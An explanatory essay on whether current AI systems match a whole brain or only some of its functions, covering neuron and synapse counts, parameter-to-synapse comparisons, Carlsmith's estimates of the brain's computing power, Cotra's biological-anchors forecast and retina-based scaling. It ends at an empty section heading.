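# Do today's AI systems match a whole brain or only some of its functions?

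## What would it mean for an AI system to match a whole brain?

A person's brain does many jobs at once, such as recognising faces, storing memories, moving the hands, producing speech and keeping the body at a steady temperature. A rat's brain does much the same, apart from producing speech. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to build machines with some of these abilities, and they disagree about how much of a brain's range current machines cover. Some machines now solve problems in research-level mathematics, but a number of researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, hold that no machine matches a rat.

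Sceptics think current AI does only a small part of what brains do. In their view, it handles text, images, games and formal problems, but very little of what an animal needs to get through a day. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that a maggot "knows things" about its surroundings in a sense that does not apply to any computer.

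Some people argue that today's AI systems are already general, because a single system can now write software, translate a letter, summarise a contract and work through a proof. Even the Quanta article says neural networks are better than rodents at writing essays, doing mathematics and playing chess.

The two camps often mean different things by "match" and "brain." Here, functional scope means the range of different jobs that a brain or an AI system can do. Scope is distinct from skill, so a chess program can beat the world champion and still have very narrow scope because it can only play chess.

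### Neurons and artificial networks

Neurons, or nerve cells, signal to one another by releasing chemicals that either excite or quiet the receiving cell. If the excitation is strong enough, an electrical pulse runs down that cell's long fiber, and the branches at the end release chemicals toward the next cells. The junction through which one neuron influences another is called a synapse. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, puts the number of neurons in the average human brain at 86 billion, and Quanta Magazine gives a figure of 100 trillion for the connections among them. Brains learn in large part by strengthening some synapses and weakening others.

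An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units, loosely modelled on this scheme. Each unit multiplies every input by a number, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the connection strengths, and f is often a simple rule such as "replace any negative total with zero". With inputs of 2 and 3 and strengths of 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so the unit outputs 0. Each adjustable number in the network is called a parameter, and people often compare it to a synapse.

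Training sets the network's parameters automatically. The network produces an answer, the training program measures the error, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The program repeats this a very large number of times. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict text. Developers usually train it further to answer, reason and use tools. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. For example, it might search a set of files, edit a program and run it to check whether the edit worked.

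### What the parts of a brain do

In a 2022 blog post describing the brain in machine learning terms, Beren likens it to ten or fifteen partly independent systems that have different specialities and communicate constantly, with a thin layer of innate machinery around them.

The cortex, the brain's outer sheet, handles perception, planning and voluntary movement, and in people a small part of it handles language. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, adjusts movements already under way, helps maintain balance and posture, and contributes to learning motor skills, according to Neurotorium's *signalling pathways of the cerebellum*. The hippocampus helps form memories of events and keep track of where the animal is. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select actions and learn which ones bring rewards.

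That leaves the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, body temperature and the daily rhythm, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness. On Beren's account, the inborn machinery also sets the goals for the rest of the brain, because what counts as a reward depends on the state of the body. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, for example, and the learning systems elsewhere work towards whatever is currently rewarding. He adds that the hypothalamus and brainstem can sustain basic behaviour on their own.

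The best region-by-region figures are for the mouse. *A method to estimate the cellular composition of the mouse brain* (Rodarie, Verasztó and colleagues, 2022) estimates the number of inhibitory neurons (cells that damp the activity of others) in each region and their share of the region's neurons. Dividing the number by the share gives the total neuron counts used here.

| Part of the mouse brain | Some of its jobs | Neurons (millions) | Share of all neurons |
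|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Coordination, balance, motor learning | 42 | 59% |
| Cortex (without the areas for smell) | Perception, planning, voluntary movement | 8.9 | 12% |
| Olfactory areas | Smell | 8.2 | 11% |
| Hippocampus and its neighbours | Memory of events, navigation | 4.9 | 7% |
| Brainstem | Breathing, heartbeat, wakefulness | 2.4 | 3% |
| Basal ganglia (roughly) | Selecting actions, learning from reward | 2.0 | 3% |
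| Thalamus | Relaying signals to and from the cortex | 1.4 | 2% |
| Hypothalamus | Hunger, temperature, daily rhythm | 1.2 | 2% |

The numbers in the table are good for rough proportions but not much more. Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues (2018), in *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, compared published cell counts and found that two studies of the same region typically differed by a factor of 1.8, and in the worst case by a factor of 13. Mice vary too. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports about 50 million neurons in one laboratory strain, whereas earlier work found about 70 million in another. The newest technique, which counts cells by their gene activity in thin slices, cannot separate tightly packed cells, so it undercounts the cerebellum, the region that matters most to the total. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal spatial atlas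 of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, used it and found only 3.5 million neurons in the entire cerebellum, then scaled the figure up to 41.8 million to agree with older counts.

### Size, performance and workings

Saying that a machine matches a brain may mean that it is as large, that it does the same things as well, or that it does them in the same way. None of these claims implies another.

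Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He noted that a computer this powerful would still need the right software to have the brain's abilities, and that finding it may be very hard. He also warned that his methods do not identify the smallest computer that would suffice, since the most efficient way to perform a task may be nothing like the brain's.

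A system can also match a circuit's performance without sharing its workings. Carlsmith discusses a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which produces the rhythms that drive certain muscles. He suspects that a program could generate these rhythms without modelling neurons at all. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist and expert on the circuit, told him that its biological mechanisms also keep the transitions smooth when it switches between modes of operation, and that most computational models fail to capture this. Whether the simple program matches the circuit's performance therefore depends on whether smooth transitions count as part of the circuit's job, and people can disagree about that even for a circuit this small.

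The sceptics have a strong case on workings, because a real neuron is much more complicated than the unit in the formula above. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that signals how far the body has stretched by how fast it fires. Carlsmith cites researchers who needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. He cautions that this does not show a neuron can do whatever such a network can, just as needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane would not show that a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can.

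How much these differences count against AI depends on what people want from it. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, separates scientists, who hope to build a machine that thinks like a human, from technologists, who just want to solve a difficult problem. For technologists, it is not a defect if a system works differently from a brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* gives the example of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which are surprisingly powerful but very unlike a brain because they have no internal dynamics and no way to tell time.

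Cobb's complaint that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all" is therefore about how the machines work, and it cannot show that they perform badly. His remark about what the maggot "knows" is harder to classify. If "knows" means that the maggot gets by in its surroundings, the claim is about performance, and one could test it by putting a robot in the maggot's position. If it means that the maggot has some kind of understanding that no computer has, whatever the computer does, no such test would settle it.

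### One system or many, a rodent or a person

Quanta Magazine credits neural networks with beating world champions at chess and Go, predicting the structure of almost any known protein, and writing a story about McDonald's in the style of Jane Austen. Different programs did these things. Together, AI systems cover far more of a brain's functions than any one system does. There will always be better evidence that some AI system can do each task than that one system can do them all.

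A brain does its jobs together, in real time and with one body. It plans for tomorrow while it regulates blood pressure, and it can interrupt a daydream to brush a spider off the shoulder. Beren estimates that the full sequence from perception through planning to movement takes 100 to 200 milliseconds. When a hungry rat smells food and hears a cat, what it does next depends on smell, hearing, hunger, memory of the place and control of its legs. Separate programs for each of these would not produce the rat's behaviour until someone connected them, and connecting them might be most of the work.

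However, if Beren is right that a brain is itself a collection of specialised systems, then AI being made of separate systems is not a decisive objection to saying it matches a whole brain. It is also unclear which abilities count as an agent's own. When an agent passes a chess position to a chess program and reports the move, one could say that chess is within the agent's scope because the agent gets the job done, or that it isn't because the skill is in the chess program. The definition of an agent does not settle this.

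The standard also depends on whose brain the machine has to match. A mouse has nearly as many neurons in its olfactory areas as in the rest of its cortex, excluding the hippocampus. In humans, by Beren's rough figures, smell takes up 2 or 3% of the cortex and vision about 27%. So a machine must be very good at smelling to match a mouse, but it doesn't need language. Matching a person requires language, though a poor sense of smell would be acceptable. A machine can outdo most people at algebra and still fall short of a mouse, because algebra isn't something a mouse's brain does.

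Some of the brain's jobs make sense only for an animal. It seems unfair to mark down a machine for failing to regulate blood pressure when it has no blood. Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking only about cognitive tasks, which is reasonable, but cognitive tasks are hard to separate from bodily ones. Hunger, for example, is part of maintaining the body, but it also determines what a rat tries to do.

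### Why neuron counts mislead

The number of neurons in a brain region doesn't measure how much of the brain's work the region does, as the human cerebellum shows. According to BioNumbers' *Distribution of neurons in adult brain*, the cerebellum holds 80.2% of the brain's neurons in 10.3% of its mass. The cortex has 19% of the neurons and 81.8% of the mass. The rest of the brain, including the basal ganglia and the brainstem, has the remaining 0.8% of the neurons.

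Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells. Beren estimates that they have about five synapses each, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for a typical large neuron in the cortex. He estimates that the cerebellum has about as many connections as one large region of the cortex. So the two most obvious ways to measure a brain region's size, counting cells and counting connections, give very different results.

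A few people are born without a cerebellum. Live Science's *Extraordinary Brain* describes a woman in China who went to her doctors at 24 with nausea and vomiting. Scans showed a large fluid-filled space where her cerebellum should have been. She had felt dizzy all her life, had not walked until she was four and had never walked steadily, but she had otherwise lived a normal life. NORD, the American organisation for rare disorders, also describes clumsiness, walking that may come only between the ages of four and seven, late and often difficult speech, and intelligence that may be unaffected. Constantin's *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* notes intellectual disability in some cases, though many of the people it describes lived independently and held jobs.

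These people never had a cerebellum, so the rest of the brain had all of childhood to adapt, and an adult who loses one may fare worse. They also have serious trouble with movement. Still, nobody would say the Chinese patient has one-fifth of a person's abilities, as we would expect if ability were proportional to the number of neurons. By contrast, the brainstem is part of the 0.8%, and a person cannot breathe unaided without it.

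Elephants are an example of the same point on a larger scale. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because of some specialisation in sensing and movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had about 6 billion, compared with about 17 billion in a human's. Counts also vary widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites one study in which the cortex held from 10 to 25 billion neurons, which is unlikely to mean that some of the subjects could do two and a half times as many things as others.

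### Is there a fraction to measure?

The fraction of a brain that an AI system matches depends on how the brain is measured. A machine that did everything the human cortex does and nothing more would match 19% of the brain by number of neurons, but 82% by mass. For a machine that did only the work of the cerebellum, the figures would be 80% and 10%. Counting functions instead would require deciding whether vision is one function or thirty, and whether it should have the same weight as breathing.

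Choosing better units may not solve the problem. Carlsmith reports a comparison to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Both move loads, but a wheelbarrow uses a wheel, needs a person to push it, and is no good at jumping, kicking or climbing a bank. In a narrow garden, it may be the better of the two. Measuring the horse's legs more precisely wouldn't improve this description, because the wheelbarrow does one useful thing that legs also do, by other means, and doesn't correspond to any portion of a leg.

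If AI systems stand to brains as wheelbarrows stand to horses, "this model is a tenth of a brain" is neither true nor false until someone says what it means. Carlsmith still finds some use in such comparisons. One of his methods estimates how much computing power a whole brain's work requires by scaling up from a part whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex. He gives these results less weight than his other estimates, partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing and partly because the retina may differ a good deal from the rest of the brain. But he does count the visual cortex as weak evidence.

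The objection also does not rule out more modest claims. One can correctly say that an AI system performs one brain function and lacks another without estimating what percentage of the brain it matches.

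## Are today's networks as large as an animal's brain, and does size predict ability?

Some people compare the number of parameters in a network with the number of synapses in a brain. The largest networks with published sizes have more parameters than a mouse's brain has synapses, but at least a hundred times fewer than a person's. Others estimate how much arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to match the brain. By that measure, the world may already have had powerful enough computers in 2020. Neither measure has predicted well what networks can do.

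### Measuring networks in bees

The beepower is a half-serious unit for the size of a neural network, equal to a billion parameters. A honeybee has about a billion synapses in its mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that help it learn and remember smells and that some biologists liken to the mammalian cortex.

The billion comes from multiplying the number of neurons in the mushroom bodies by the number of synapses per neuron. Counts put the neurons at about 170,000, but the technique tends to overcount, so 140,000 is probably closer. The figure of about 7,000 synapses per neuron comes from humans, and the calculation assumes that bees are similar.

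140,000 neurons × 7,000 synapses each = 980 million synapses

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 175 times the estimated one billion synapses in the part of a bee's brain counted here. The human cortex has about 140 trillion synapses, or 800 times as many as GPT-3 has parameters. The bee estimate is rough because it leaves out the rest of the brain and assumes 7,000 synapses per neuron, which could easily be wrong for an insect. But even a tenfold error would leave GPT-3 with many more parameters than the bee has synapses, and far fewer than the human cortex has.

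The same calculation works for a mouse, which has about as many synapses per neuron as a person. A mouse has about 29 million neurons, not counting the cerebellum, where most cells have only a handful of synapses. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, that gives about 200 billion synapses.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. The recent entries in the table are therefore open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish the parameters for anyone to download.

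| Brain or network | Synapses or parameters | Size in bees |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee (mushroom bodies only) | about 1 billion | 1 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 175 |
| Mouse (without the cerebellum) | about 200 billion | 200 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 540 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | 671 billion | 671 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) and K2.5 (2026) (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
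| Human | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 100,000 to 1 million |

By this count, Kimi K2 is as large as five mouse brains. It is hard to see what the comparison predicts, because Kimi K2 can write software, which no mouse can do, but lacks a mouse's ability to find its way home in the dark.

### From synapses to computing power

The second way to measure size starts from an observation about cells. Whatever happens inside a brain cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. Carlsmith reasons that a program could therefore leave out most of a cell's chemistry, provided that it reproduced the cell's signalling. This is the basis of his mechanistic method, which estimates a brain's computing power by counting its cells, synapses and signals. Most of the work is in one multiplication:

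synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal = FLOP/s

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of them done per second.

Carlsmith uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). The number of signals is harder to estimate. Several older estimates assumed that each synapse receives about 100 a second, which he thinks is far too many because signals use energy. One study he relies on puts the average in the cortex at 0.16 a second, and finds that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrical recordings often suggest higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. He settles on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on chips that imitate nervous systems, still uses the same range of synapses and a rate within his, 0.7 signals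 a second.

The last quantity to estimate is the arithmetic per signal. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can do this with a single addition, which gives the low estimate of 1 FLOP. In a real cell the effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one engineer allows 40 FLOP to capture that. Carlsmith allows 100 to cover anything else the simple model omits.

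Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A program would also have to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program might have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. With a very simple rule and 100 updates a second, this takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. With the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic and fairly detailed description of a neuron's electrical behaviour, it takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Including this step does not change the range of the overall estimate.

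Carlsmith thinks learning fits within it too, partly because training an artificial network in the usual way only about doubles the computation needed to run it. He expects the brain's other forms of signalling to add little. Neuropeptides, for instance, are chemical messengers that spread slowly through groups of cells, and a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them.

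Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He trained as a philosopher, and he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this.

If he is right, existing hardware is fast enough. In 2020 a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would reach his central figure of 10¹⁵, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10¹⁷. But a computer also needs enough memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step.

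### Why the range could be wrong

The estimate depends heavily on how much detail a program has to copy. Carlsmith reports one set of estimates that runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a simulation of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for a simulation of single molecules. His own range could be too low, mainly because he counts computation for a synapse only when a signal arrives. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, the total would start at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Some neurons also work on very fine timescales. An owl's hearing, for example, depends on cells that can detect timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second.

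Processing inside single neurons could raise estimates of the brain's computation more than any other factor. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites, which do some processing before signals reach the cell body. To measure how much, David Beniaguev and colleagues, who built the seven-layer network mentioned earlier, fed random inputs to a simulated cortical neuron in 2020 and trained networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When they removed it from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to simulate one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or two million times his central estimate for the brain.

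He treats this result as suggestive and no more. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves expected that a smaller network might do the job, and they were asking for very precise predictions. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the report and later co-founded Anthropic, offered a general reason to expect dendrites to be cheap: they branch like a tree, which limits how many separate calculations they can perform. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding the inputs up costs 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether to fire costs perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. Now suppose that the inputs arrive on ten branches, each of which does its own processing before passing on a result:

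10 branches × (100 additions + 10) + 10 additions + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The more sophisticated neuron needs only 11% more computation. Even giving every input its own processing step would increase the computation only about elevenfold.

Carlsmith points out that this argument is weaker than it looks, because it compares the two neurons at a single moment, with every input counted. His main estimate counts only inputs that carry a signal, and there are few of those. If a program had to recalculate the branches every millisecond, whether or not a signal arrived, they could make his total a hundred or a thousand times larger. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to train a living neuron to do something that normally takes a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another of the report's advisers, was very sceptical that one neuron could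 do it.

The range could also be too high. Recordings suggest that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. This may be because individual neurons are noisy, so the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity. A digital computer is much less noisy, so it would not need this redundancy.

Carlsmith also tries the method on the graphics chip mentioned above, whose computing power is known. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, or tiny switches, and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who did not understand it might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Counting the parts of a brain could overestimate its computing power in the same way, or underestimate it if the parts that matter are smaller than neurons and synapses. Carlsmith finds the case for lower numbers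 stronger overall.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gets a lower figure by counting only the part of the brain needed for having a mind at all. Much of the brain is used for running the body, the senses and movement, and people born with only one hemisphere can function normally, so this part might take only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That figure may be right for a question about minds, but it is wrong for a question about whole brains because it leaves out coordination, perception and control of the body, which are the functions that sceptics say AI lacks.

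### What a parameter is worth

The table of bees and mice treats one parameter as equal to one synapse. We can test this by comparing how much information each holds. Of the studies Carlsmith cites, one finds at least 4.7 bits per synapse, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice, and others find as little as a quarter of a bit. Engineers often store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits, but they can usually cut it to 8 without losing much performance. At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters hold about 1 terabyte. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a human brain holds between 59 and 590 terabytes, depending on the number of synapses. At a quarter of a bit and the lower synapse count, it holds about 3 terabytes. On these estimates, the brain holds anywhere from about 3 to 590 times as much as the model.

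Bits may be the wrong unit for comparing synapses with parameters, though. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, whereas a synapse keeps changing, sometimes within a second and sometimes over years. Some theorists describe each synapse with many interacting variables, because simpler synapses either overwrite old memories or fail to store new ones. If they are right, it would take many parameters to represent one synapse.

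By Carlsmith's count, Beniaguev's seven-layer network did about 9 million multiplications for each millisecond of the simulated neuron's activity, or about 7,000 for each of the neuron's 1,278 inputs. If each synapse were worth 7,000 parameters, a network would need close to 10¹⁸ parameters to match a human brain.

*Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper about hardware for very large networks, suggests that human-level intelligence may need 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, because real neurons behave in more complicated ways than artificial ones. The paper leaves open whether future AI will need models that large. Its estimates span a factor of a million, so the argument puts almost no limit on what a smaller network could do.

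Networks also differ in how much of them is active at once. At 0.1 to 1 signals a second per synapse, only 1 to 10% of the brain's synapses carry a signal in any given tenth of a second. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every word it produces. Many newer models are more like the brain in this respect. Kimi K2 contains hundreds of smaller networks and sends each word through only a few of them, so it uses about 3% of its parameters at a time, or 32 billion out of a trillion.

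Kimi K2 is the size of 1,000 bee brains if you count all of its trillion parameters, or 32 bee brains if you count only the 32 billion it uses on each word. The total is the better measure of how much it can store, and the smaller count is the better measure of how much work it does on each word. By the smaller count, it is less than a fifth of the size of GPT-3 and less than a sixth of the size of a mouse brain, but it is far more capable than GPT-3.

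Each parameter in use requires about 2 FLOP per word, one to multiply and one to add, so Kimi K2 needs roughly 64 billion FLOP to produce a word. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does as much computation in one second as Kimi K2 does to produce about 16,000 words. Either the brain does a great deal besides what language models do, or it uses its resources much less efficiently, or the estimate of 10¹⁵ is too high, but these numbers don't show which.

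### A forecast based on brain size

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used his estimate in a 2020 report to predict when AI would transform the world. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains this long, technical report, known as "biological anchors", for lay readers. Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating scientific research.

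In the part of the framework that most affects the result, Cotra assumed that such an AI would need to be about ten times the size of a human brain, because artificial networks may be less efficient than brains. She then estimated how much computing it would take to train a network of that size. A larger network needs more arithmetic for each attempt at a task. Longer attempts also need more, so a million attempts at a month-long project take far more computing than a million attempts at labelling a photograph. When Karnofsky was writing in 2021, training a network this large on the longest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

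Finally, Cotra estimated when a company could pay the cost by projecting cheaper chips, better training methods and bigger budgets. She combined this approach with several others, including one based on the total computation in all animal brains, mostly those of nematode worms, over evolutionary history. Her overall forecast put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

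The framework also put GPT-3 at slightly less than the size of a mouse's brain, and large models from before 2020 at about the size of a honeybee's. Cotra used these comparisons to check her figures. She argued that if she had underestimated the necessary computing by a factor of ten billion, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly. If she had overestimated it by as much, they should already have matched primates or large birds.

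The check could catch only enormous errors, and it assumed that language models fit on a scale from flies to primates. GPT-3 does not. Karnofsky compares it to a person who puts no more than a second of thought into each word, and adds that it was much smaller than a human brain. GPT-3 was the size of a mouse's brain, but it did a passable version of something only humans do and nothing that a mouse does, so "mouse-level" described only its size.

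### How the forecast has fared

A median in the 2050s now looks far too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thinks that Cotra got most of the difficult things right, including the huge growth in spending on data centres. Her main mistake was expecting training methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, and had acknowledged that this was the part of the model she had researched least.

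Because of this and smaller errors, the forecast put growth in effective computing power at a factor of 3.6 a year, when it was actually 10.7. Effective computing power counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently developers use it. Alexander says the forecast involves a gap of about twelve factors of ten, which takes about 22 years to cross at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. A more careful calculation gives a similar answer. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model gave a median of 2043 for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly what people can. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

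On this account, the forecast failed because computing became more effective sooner than Cotra expected, and her comparison with the brain may still be sound. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to Alexander, disagrees, arguing that estimating the amount of computing required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It argues that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection with reality, and that an estimate dominated by nematodes gives little reason to trust the others. It adds that models now improve partly by doing more computing while they answer a question, which Cotra's extrapolations did not allow for.

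The critic is right that averaging cannot fix bad estimates, but Alexander can answer the objection about worms. He says the forecast barely changes if only the human-brain estimate is kept. Nobody will know how much computing transformative AI requires until someone builds it.

Cotra revised her views again in March 2026, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts she had made that January already seemed "much too conservative". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, models could succeed about half the time on some software tasks that are easy to check and would take a person between a month and several years. It estimated that the tasks models could complete reliably were much shorter.

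Newer forecasts have largely stopped using brains as a yardstick. The AI Futures Project estimates how much computing an AI programmer will need from the length of the coding tasks that models can already complete (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. Measuring what models do has an advantage over measuring their size, but it covers only the kind of work that someone has measured.

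### When size does predict ability

If developers build two networks in the same way and train them well, the larger one usually does better, and Alexander notes that this pattern has mostly held. But networks seldom differ only in size. In 2022 DeepMind released Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test.

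Training can also change what a network does without changing its size. Before Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the network already had a trillion parameters, which made it as large as five mouse brains, but the parameters held random values and the model could do nothing useful. Similarly, young children have more synapses than adults, though they can do less.

A count can help us judge whether hardware is likely to be the obstacle. By Carlsmith's figures, a computer with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and enough memory probably has the computing power to match a person. A less powerful computer is harder to judge, because it might do the same work more efficiently. In either case, the count doesn't show which functions a network has learned. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm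 across a wide range of situations, and Carlsmith saw no sign that a shortage of computing power was the main barrier.

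## If a network matches one part of the brain, what follows about the rest?

The functional method uses a program that does the work of one brain region to estimate roughly how much computing the whole brain's work would take. Its estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, largely because people disagree about what the region does and how much of the brain's work that represents. It is even harder to draw conclusions about the brain's other abilities from a match with one region. Naming the object in a photograph is only a small part of what the visual cortex does, although networks can do it about as well as people and their internal values predict a good deal of the activity there.

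### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. It sends its output to the brain through about a million cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Carlsmith reconstructs an early estimate that the roboticist Hans Moravec based on the retina in 1988.

Moravec treated the retina as doing two things, finding edges and detecting motion. In his experience with robot vision, each such operation took a computer about 100 calculations. People can no longer tell separate images apart when they arrive faster than about ten a second, so he allowed each output cell ten operations a second:

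1,000,000 output cells × 100 calculations × 10 a second = 10⁹ calculations a second

The next step is to decide how many retinas' worth of work a brain does, and the answer depends on what one counts.

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain (calculations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
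| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

Estimates of the retina's weight differ by a factor of 20. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams, and a later author put it at 0.4. Moravec preferred to scale from the retina to the whole brain by mass and volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written on brain emulation, preferred to scale by neuron count, because the two tissues are built so differently.

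Moravec's calculation also leaves out some of the retina's work. The retina anticipates where a moving object is going and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. It adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day.

### Why newer retina models cost so much more

More recently, researchers have trained networks to predict the electrical pulses of retinal cells. In 2017 Batty and colleagues did this for primate cells responding to a film of natural scenes, and accounted for about 80% of the explainable variation. Two years later Maheswaranathan and colleagues did it for salamander cells. Their predictions correlated with the cells' responses at more than 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability.

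Carlsmith worked out how much computation these networks require. The primate network uses about 10⁵ FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds of activity, or about 10⁸ FLOP/s, and he assumes that each cell needs its own copy. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, but most of that is for a first layer that many cells can share. That works out to about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell if 2,500 cells share it, or 2 × 10⁹ if only ten do, as in a typical experiment. He uses the lower figure, but isn't very confident that 2,500 is the right number.

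With a million output cells, the whole retina then needs 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 or 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling the retina estimate up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Some of the gap arises because the programs do different jobs. Moravec asked how much computation it takes to find edges and motion. The newer networks have to reproduce the pulses of particular cells, including any quirks that don't affect what the animal sees. They may also be larger than necessary, since nobody has yet shown how small a network could do the job. Carlsmith points out that an ordinary image classifier, a network that names the main object in a picture, takes in about 150,000 numbers per image and runs on about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The salamander network uses twice as much computation to predict how 2,500 cells respond to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. A classifier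 also has to find edges, so it probably does some of the retina's work with much less computation.

But the newer models are incomplete. They were trained on a narrow range of scenes and don't adapt to changes in light as a real retina does.

The retina is also not typical of the brain. It changes less with experience than the cortex does, and signals pass through it mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex has many loops. If learning takes a lot of computing, scaling up from the retina underestimates the computing power of the whole brain. Moravec expected the estimate to be too high instead, because vision matters so much to survival that the retina may have evolved to do more computing than the same amount of average brain tissue.

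### From an image classifier to a whole brain

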